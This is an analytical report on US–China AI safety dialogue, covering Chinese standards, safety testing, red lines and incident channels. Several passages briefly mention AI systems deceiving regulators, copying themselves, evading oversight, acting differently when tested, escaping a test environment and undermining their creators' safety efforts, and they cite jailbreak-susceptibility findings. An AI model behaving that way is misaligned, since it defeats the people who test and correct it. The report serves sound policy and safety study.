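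One of the bodies behind the standards helped write a set of sample questions that test whether a model recognises that advocating human rights can threaten state power. Colville also questioned Chinese chatbots. When he asked for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and described the government's efforts to preserve minority cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives.

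Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 safety commitments contributed to these standards. Western researchers had cited the commitments as a sign of convergence, but Colville thinks the standards are a better guide to what the signatories meant by the commitments. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites new research that found political requirements are increasingly embedded in China's technical standards for generative AI.

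Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese evaluations focus less on abilities relevant to national security and more, "though not exclusively", on politically sensitive content. They see this difference as a reason to discuss what both countries should test and to define terms carefully. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes a Chinese standard for responding to AI emergencies. The standard gives large-scale AI misinformation as an example of the most severe type of incident, but it doesn't explicitly cover the risks of the most advanced models. An official using it might alert Washington to a wave of false news but not to a model that had escaped a test environment.

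Colville shows convincingly that political control comes first, but he doesn't argue that it excludes all other concerns. He notes that some of the 31 risks match international standards, and he supports dialogue on catastrophic risks.

Sheehan best answers the wider worry. He writes that China built its system of mandatory registration and testing to control information, but that regulators have since used it for labelling AI-generated content and for strict rules on companion chatbots, and are developing safeguards for AI agents. The Chinese government can already make companies test their models for political offences, a power few American regulators have, and it could also make them test whether the models help with biological weapons.

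Beijing has also been willing to hold its companies back. According to *Nathan Goes to China*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode that Nathan Labenz recorded after a visit in July 2026, regulators stopped Chinese companies from launching chatbots for about six months in 2023 while they wrote standards. The delay is good evidence that China will slow its industry for a goal it cares about, but much weaker evidence that reducing catastrophic risk is such a goal, because the early rules were mainly about information.

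### How Chinese developers test and what they disclose

The sceptics have firmer evidence on how companies and their models behave. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, names five companies with fuller safety frameworks in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, all of them American: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examines seven Chinese developers and warns that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

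Chinese measurements show a similar pattern. Concordia runs a monitoring platform that scores models on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the GPT and Claude models stayed at low risk in every area. Risk scores for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose sharply and then fell, including in cyber offence. The decline suggests that Chinese developers can improve their safeguards fairly quickly when they try.

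On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz accepts that Chinese safeguards are weaker but disputes that nationality explains the gap. He argues that OpenAI and Anthropic raise the American average, and that much of the difference would disappear without them. This conclusion is favorable to Anthropic, which sponsors the podcast. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the hardest to trick into breaking their rules, Google's and xAI's easier, and Chinese models easier still. His findings partly support Labenz, since American companies also differ from one another, though the Chinese ones still rank last.

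The American frameworks also have flaws. The Future of Life Institute says they sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits, and it urges Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause development. Disclosure in China has improved from a low base. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had shared more about how it assesses risks. By Labenz's count, five of ten Chinese companies publish safety evaluations. He suspects that the Seoul frameworks are missing because the government sets standards and a company would overstep by publishing its own. That may explain why the frameworks are missing, but the companies did sign the Seoul pledges.

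State-backed institutions have done more than the companies. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI. It sets "yellow lines", at which a developer should strengthen safeguards, and "red lines", at which it should suspend work or withdraw the system. They also tested Chinese and foreign models against the framework for dangers such as deception and self-replication. AI Frontiers calls this a significant step and notes that the lab used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Using the same software makes results easier to compare, even if the two governments mean different things by "safety".

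CAICT's evaluations have become more regular too. In *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Jeffrey Ding, one of Siddiqui's co-authors on the document study, writes that CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publish the results. Published results would address some of the complaint about disclosure, but companies choose whether to register, and those with the weakest safeguards have the least reason to.

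Research has grown fastest. Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* report for 2026, published in July, covers the previous twelve months. According to Labenz, Concordia's database of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI shows output rising from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. Many of the papers examine the same problems as Western work, such as models that behave differently when they detect a test. More research doesn't by itself make products safer. In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across the models it monitors, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold.

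Much of this evidence comes from Concordia, which helped write the Shanghai framework, runs the monitoring platform, counts the papers and supplied some of the documents in Siddiqui's study. Its willingness to publish poor results for Chinese models makes it more credible. But it is one organisation with a mission to promote AI safety, and its prominence may make the Chinese field look larger and more coordinated than it is.

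The sharpest practical disagreement is over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Chinese regulation applies mainly to the service a company offers, and officials seem confident that they could remove a dangerous model from domestic platforms. American safety researchers focus on what anyone could do with the model itself. Labenz thinks the Chinese approach overlooks the risk in other countries, because no other government could remove a model so thoroughly once people had downloaded it.

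Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Chinese developers were improving their open-weight models' cyber skills while some American laboratories slowed their releases over security risks. Z.ai presented its new model, GLM-5.3, as a tool for defenders and said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws. Concordia's newsletter described the release as staged, which suggests some caution, but a staged release only helps until the weights are public.

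### Cooperating without trust

In his interview with the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Siddiqui answers doubts about China indirectly: he says verification can make up for low trust. Verification works for promises that inspectors can check, such as a limit on computing power, but it can't make a government care about a risk.

Sheehan thinks American officials can often tell from detailed conversation whether their Chinese counterparts have put real thought and effort into a problem. This helps them predict what China will do, especially if they also look hard at its interests. He doesn't want them to believe mere assurances that Beijing takes a risk "very seriously", and he would walk away if Chinese officials only wanted to trade safety promises for chips.

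Siddiqui's test is useful because China could fail it. If Chinese officials could explain how they test whether AI models can help with biological weapons, and what they do when a model fails, Washington would have better evidence of shared concern than another speech by Xi.

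## Which kinds of talks he recommends, and what they can achieve

Such detailed conversations need suitable participants. The document study ends by dividing the agenda among four kinds of forum, leaving the most sensitive subjects to governments.

Officials would discuss how to test AI models for dangerous capabilities. Siddiqui and colleagues reason that both countries want tests but currently test for different things, so the governments would first have to agree on which dangers to look for and where to set "red lines", thresholds that no system should cross. A subgroup would work on keeping advanced AI away from non-state actors. Documents from both countries stress protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and both governments have reason to fear skilled hackers whom neither controls.

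Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, or new forums, would host talks on reliability, robustness and adversarial testing. These talks would cover the safety of commercial products, which American and Chinese companies increasingly sell abroad, and would leave out national security. Industry would lead talks on labelling AI-generated content. The authors suggest that the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which brings together leading American companies, admit Chinese companies to its discussions or open a separate track for them. They suggest this because governments and companies in both countries already want people to be able to trace where content came from.

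Siddiqui recommends Track 2 dialogues for newer ideas. Lawyers in an existing dialogue between Yale Law School and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences could compare experience with model registration and with computing thresholds, which are rules that apply once a training run uses more than a set amount of computing power. Scientists in IDAIS could discuss using AI to make AI safer, for instance by automating tests of new models. The study found strong overlap on that subject, though the recommendation also suits Siddiqui's employer.

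The authors compared documents rather than past talks, so their evidence supports their choice of subjects better than their choice of forums. They call for case studies of dialogues and interviews with experts to fill this gap. Sheehan's proposal for the Carnegie Endowment divides the work in much the same way, with sensitive exchanges in the government dialogue and less sensitive ones in Track 2.

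### Joint tests and small groups

Siddiqui goes further in his interview with the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. He wants AI institutes and national laboratories in different countries to run more joint tests, in pairs or in groups that might include Singapore, China and the UK, to build shared testing capacity and a common vocabulary for AI risks. He says both exist mainly inside the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. For the hardest geopolitical questions, he prefers narrow talks between two or a few countries. He also wants "sustained, topic-focused dialogue channels between key governments".

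Joint testing is in some tension with his 2025 paper on technical cooperation, which rated evaluations as riskier for rivals to share than verification. This doesn't come up in the interview. The tension may matter less for the group he describes, since he doesn't name the United States as a member.

The US and China would also have difficulty finding suitable partners. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people who know how to test models are often not the people who can make decisions. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models but can't stop a company from releasing one. American national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024, but in a top-secret environment, so they could share little of that work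 with China. The Chinese government has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models.

Chinese scholars have suggested easier first steps. According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposed exchanges on testing methods and joint or parallel exercises based on imagined AI emergencies. These proposals would not require either country to open its models to the other.

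Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the centre that interviewed Siddiqui, agrees that talks should concentrate on a few high-risk issues. But she warns that China won't accept risk frameworks that the US alone defines, and that AI governance can't be limited to technological powers. Siddiqui's small-format talks could solve problems faster, but Beijing would probably want some way to bring other countries in.

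### What Track 1.5 would add

Siddiqui recommends government talks and Track 2 talks separately, and doesn't argue for Track 1.5 by name in either the document study or the interview. Track 1.5 could still help with the gap the Asia Society describes, because officials could question technical experts directly.

Track 1.5 dialogues that cover AI already take place. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese agencies and think tanks met American participants, including the Asia Society, in Beijing in August 2026. It was the third meeting in a series that began in 2023, and AI was one item on a broad agenda. Concordia AI has surveyed Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues together, and Kimmel cites its count of 12 unofficial dialogues on AI between China and the West. Kimmel wants officials to spend more time on the margins of these meetings, which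 would make some of the dialogues close to Track 1.5 in practice.

### What the scientists agreed

IDAIS is among the best known of these dialogues. Its participants meet for a few days and then sign a joint statement. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* lists the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the scientists involved, along with Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

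The first statement, from Ditchley in England in 2023, called for coordinated global action on AI risks. The second, from Beijing in 2024, set red lines for AI systems, including that they should not copy themselves autonomously or deceive regulators. In Venice that September, the scientists described AI safety as a "global public good", according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

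The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 produced the most urgent statement. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future, whereas this one warned that some existing systems already tended to undermine their creators' safety efforts. It called for safety assurances from developers, verifiable red lines, and research on systems that are safe by design. The signatories included Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI. IDAIS also lists Siddiqui under the Shanghai meeting.

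The idea of red lines can be traced some way towards policy. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, proposed warning lines and red lines for AI in July 2024, after the Beijing statement. A year later his laboratory and Concordia AI published their risk framework, which sets red lines for dangers including self-replication and deception. Concordia's chief executive and researchers from the laboratory also signed the Shanghai statement. The scientists' dialogue may well have influenced the framework, but so may Western companies' safety frameworks, which it resembles.

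After that, the evidence becomes weaker. Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, a member of China's Politburo, just before the 2025 World AI Conference, but the official accounts don't specify which AI risks they discussed. In May 2026, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua called for mutually acceptable red lines on AI in nuclear command systems. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), which reported the September agreement on an AI dialogue, doesn't mention red lines. The closest official equivalent is the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, which limits what governments may delegate to AI, not what abilities a model may have.

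Siddiqui and colleagues cite Track 2 talks as evidence that the two governments could reach an initial consensus on red lines. So far, there is much stronger evidence that scientists can agree on red lines than that governments can.

### Secrets and deniability

One objection to unofficial talks is that participants may give away too much. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), identify two ways this could happen. Participants could spread knowledge that helps a rival build more dangerous systems. Even safety research can do this. For example, research into how models work internally seems to have helped developers make models that handle longer texts. Participants could also reveal how advanced their country's AI is, either deliberately, to build trust, or by accident while discussing where companies are investing.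 If a rival learned that the AI running a power grid was fragile, it could target that AI in an attack.

Guest and Williams think many useful subjects carry little of either risk. Their list includes lessons from regulation and safety testing, possible red lines, and how an AI catastrophe might happen. It also includes some technical subjects, such as methods for detecting when a system is behaving abnormally, and even details of tests for abilities that could help an AI system evade oversight.

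Computing thresholds and registration, which Siddiqui and colleagues assign to Track 2, fit easily on this list. Automated safety testing is harder to place, because an AI system that can design and run good tests of new models might also speed up ordinary AI development. Scientists would therefore be wise to discuss what such tools should test for before sharing them.

The IAPS brief covers only leaks that come from the topics discussed. It doesn't cover espionage against participants, such as hacking their laptops, which choosing harmless topics wouldn't prevent. It also doesn't weigh the risk of leaks against the benefits of talking.

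The opposite complaint is that Track 2 talks achieve nothing. The longest test of this is the dialogue on AI and national security between Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, said at a Brookings event in 2025 that the dialogue began in October 2019. It has continued through seven years of bad US–China relations. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), two American participants, Ryan Hass and David Edelman, attribute this to mutual interest rather than trust.

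Edelman, who has worked in government, says officials rarely have time for "100-hour dialogues" or long studies of every problem. Outsiders can do that work, and governments can use the results or disown them. Hass says progress comes in jumps, after meetings that seem to achieve nothing. Neither man names a government agreement that the dialogue produced. The influence of unofficial meetings is hard to check, because a government can adopt an idea from one without saying where it came from.

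An article on China-US Focus goes further and predicts that Track 2 will remain the most productive forum for AI and military security. It says participants in past meetings clarified terms, studied cases and ran simulations. These results are modest, but the failure of the first official talks shows why they are useful.

### The mismatch at Geneva

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the Americans brought technical experts to the official talks in 2024 to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor preparation, which left the two sides expecting different agendas.

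Geopolitechs, however, reports that Chinese technology agencies took part in supporting roles and that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to stabilize the wider US–China relationship, as it had seen climate talks. The Asia Society says the technical expertise the talks needed was "sorely lacking" and describes the American side as generalists too. The disagreement may be about who led the delegations and who only attended. All of these accounts support Siddiqui's preference for a narrow, agreed topic.

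Singer wants Washington to reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which the US would loosen export controls in return for Chinese safety measures. He doesn't argue the point at length, but Sheehan's idea of safety in parallel supports it. If each country makes its AI safer for its own benefit, the US doesn't need to offer China anything in return. MacCarthy and Schonander also oppose making one side's safety measures depend on concessions from the other. Under such a deal, China could easily break its safety promises, and the US would struggle to detect this or to recover the chips it had sold.

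Refusing the trade could remove one of China's reasons to attend. Singer thinks this matters less than it did in 2024, because Chinese institutions now take extreme risks more seriously. He cites as evidence the Shanghai AI Lab's tests, whose results an Anthropic co-founder described as similar to his own company's.

The Americans kept chip controls out of the September 2026 talks, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Keeping them out may become harder. Kimmel thinks export controls belong in economic channels, but in 2026 the AI dialogue also took place in an economic channel.

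### What veterans of talks think is feasible

Kimmel's poll comes close to the expert interviews proposed in the document study, and he took some of his topics from that study. The former officials and the participants in unofficial dialogues scored each topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress, and on value, meaning the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

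Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials rated only two of the twelve topics above 50 per cent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to close security holes in open-source software. The participants in unofficial dialogues were more optimistic about nearly every topic.

Four topics had the best combined scores: AI-enabled weapons threats, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk. The first three fit well within the agenda that Siddiqui and colleagues recommend for governments. The former officials' optimism about open-source software is more surprising, because that topic is an example of using AI for safety, which Siddiqui and colleagues assign to scientists. Officials may be able to discuss more of that subject than the study suggests.

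The groups might disagree about feasibility because they have had different experiences. Former officials have seen unrelated crises end talks, as when China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. People in unofficial dialogues often meet Chinese experts who already worry about AI. The poll is too small to show which group judges feasibility better.

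### A channel for AI incidents

The most concrete result of the 2026 talks is the channel for reporting AI incidents. Bessent proposed it for incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). A good reason to have one, given by Xiao, is that a country could mistake a malfunction in another's AI system for a deliberate attack.

Godek and Elmgren's IAPS proposal, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would make the channel part of a permanent forum. Officials would first agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, then share information routinely, set procedures for alerts and review each incident afterwards. Godek and Elmgren model the forum on an existing agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They think that agreement has lasted because the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and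 both sides benefit.

Past hotlines give reason for caution. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, the US defense secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military didn't connect the call. The China-US Focus article gives similar reasons to doubt the value of an AI hotline. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue that the two governments need to talk regularly. This could help officials recognise a real alert and pass it to the right people. It wouldn't help if leaders had decided not to answer, as seems to have happened in 2023.

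### How the official agenda compares

The talks of 2026 resemble the document study's recommendations in several ways:

| Subject | Forum recommended by Siddiqui and colleagues | Official US–China talks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Governments | Bessent expected an exchange of testing practices |
| Keeping AI from non-state actors | Governments | Bessent gave this as the aim in May |
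| Reliability and robustness | Standards bodies | Not on the published agenda |
| Labelling AI content | Industry groups such as C2PA | Not on the published agenda |
| Computing thresholds; using AI for safety | Track 2 | Not on the published agenda |
| Incident alerts | No specific recommendation | Agreed in September, with details unsettled |

The match is fairly close, since the study advised against spending governments' time on the missing subjects. But there is no evidence that the study influenced either government. Singer, Xiao and Cai recommended many of the same subjects, and officials had their own reasons to choose them because they feared AI-directed cyberattacks.

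Political support for going further is uncertain. In September, Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange of practices that Bessent described would be coordination in Siddiqui's terms. The joint tests that Siddiqui wants would be collaboration, and the two governments have not announced any.
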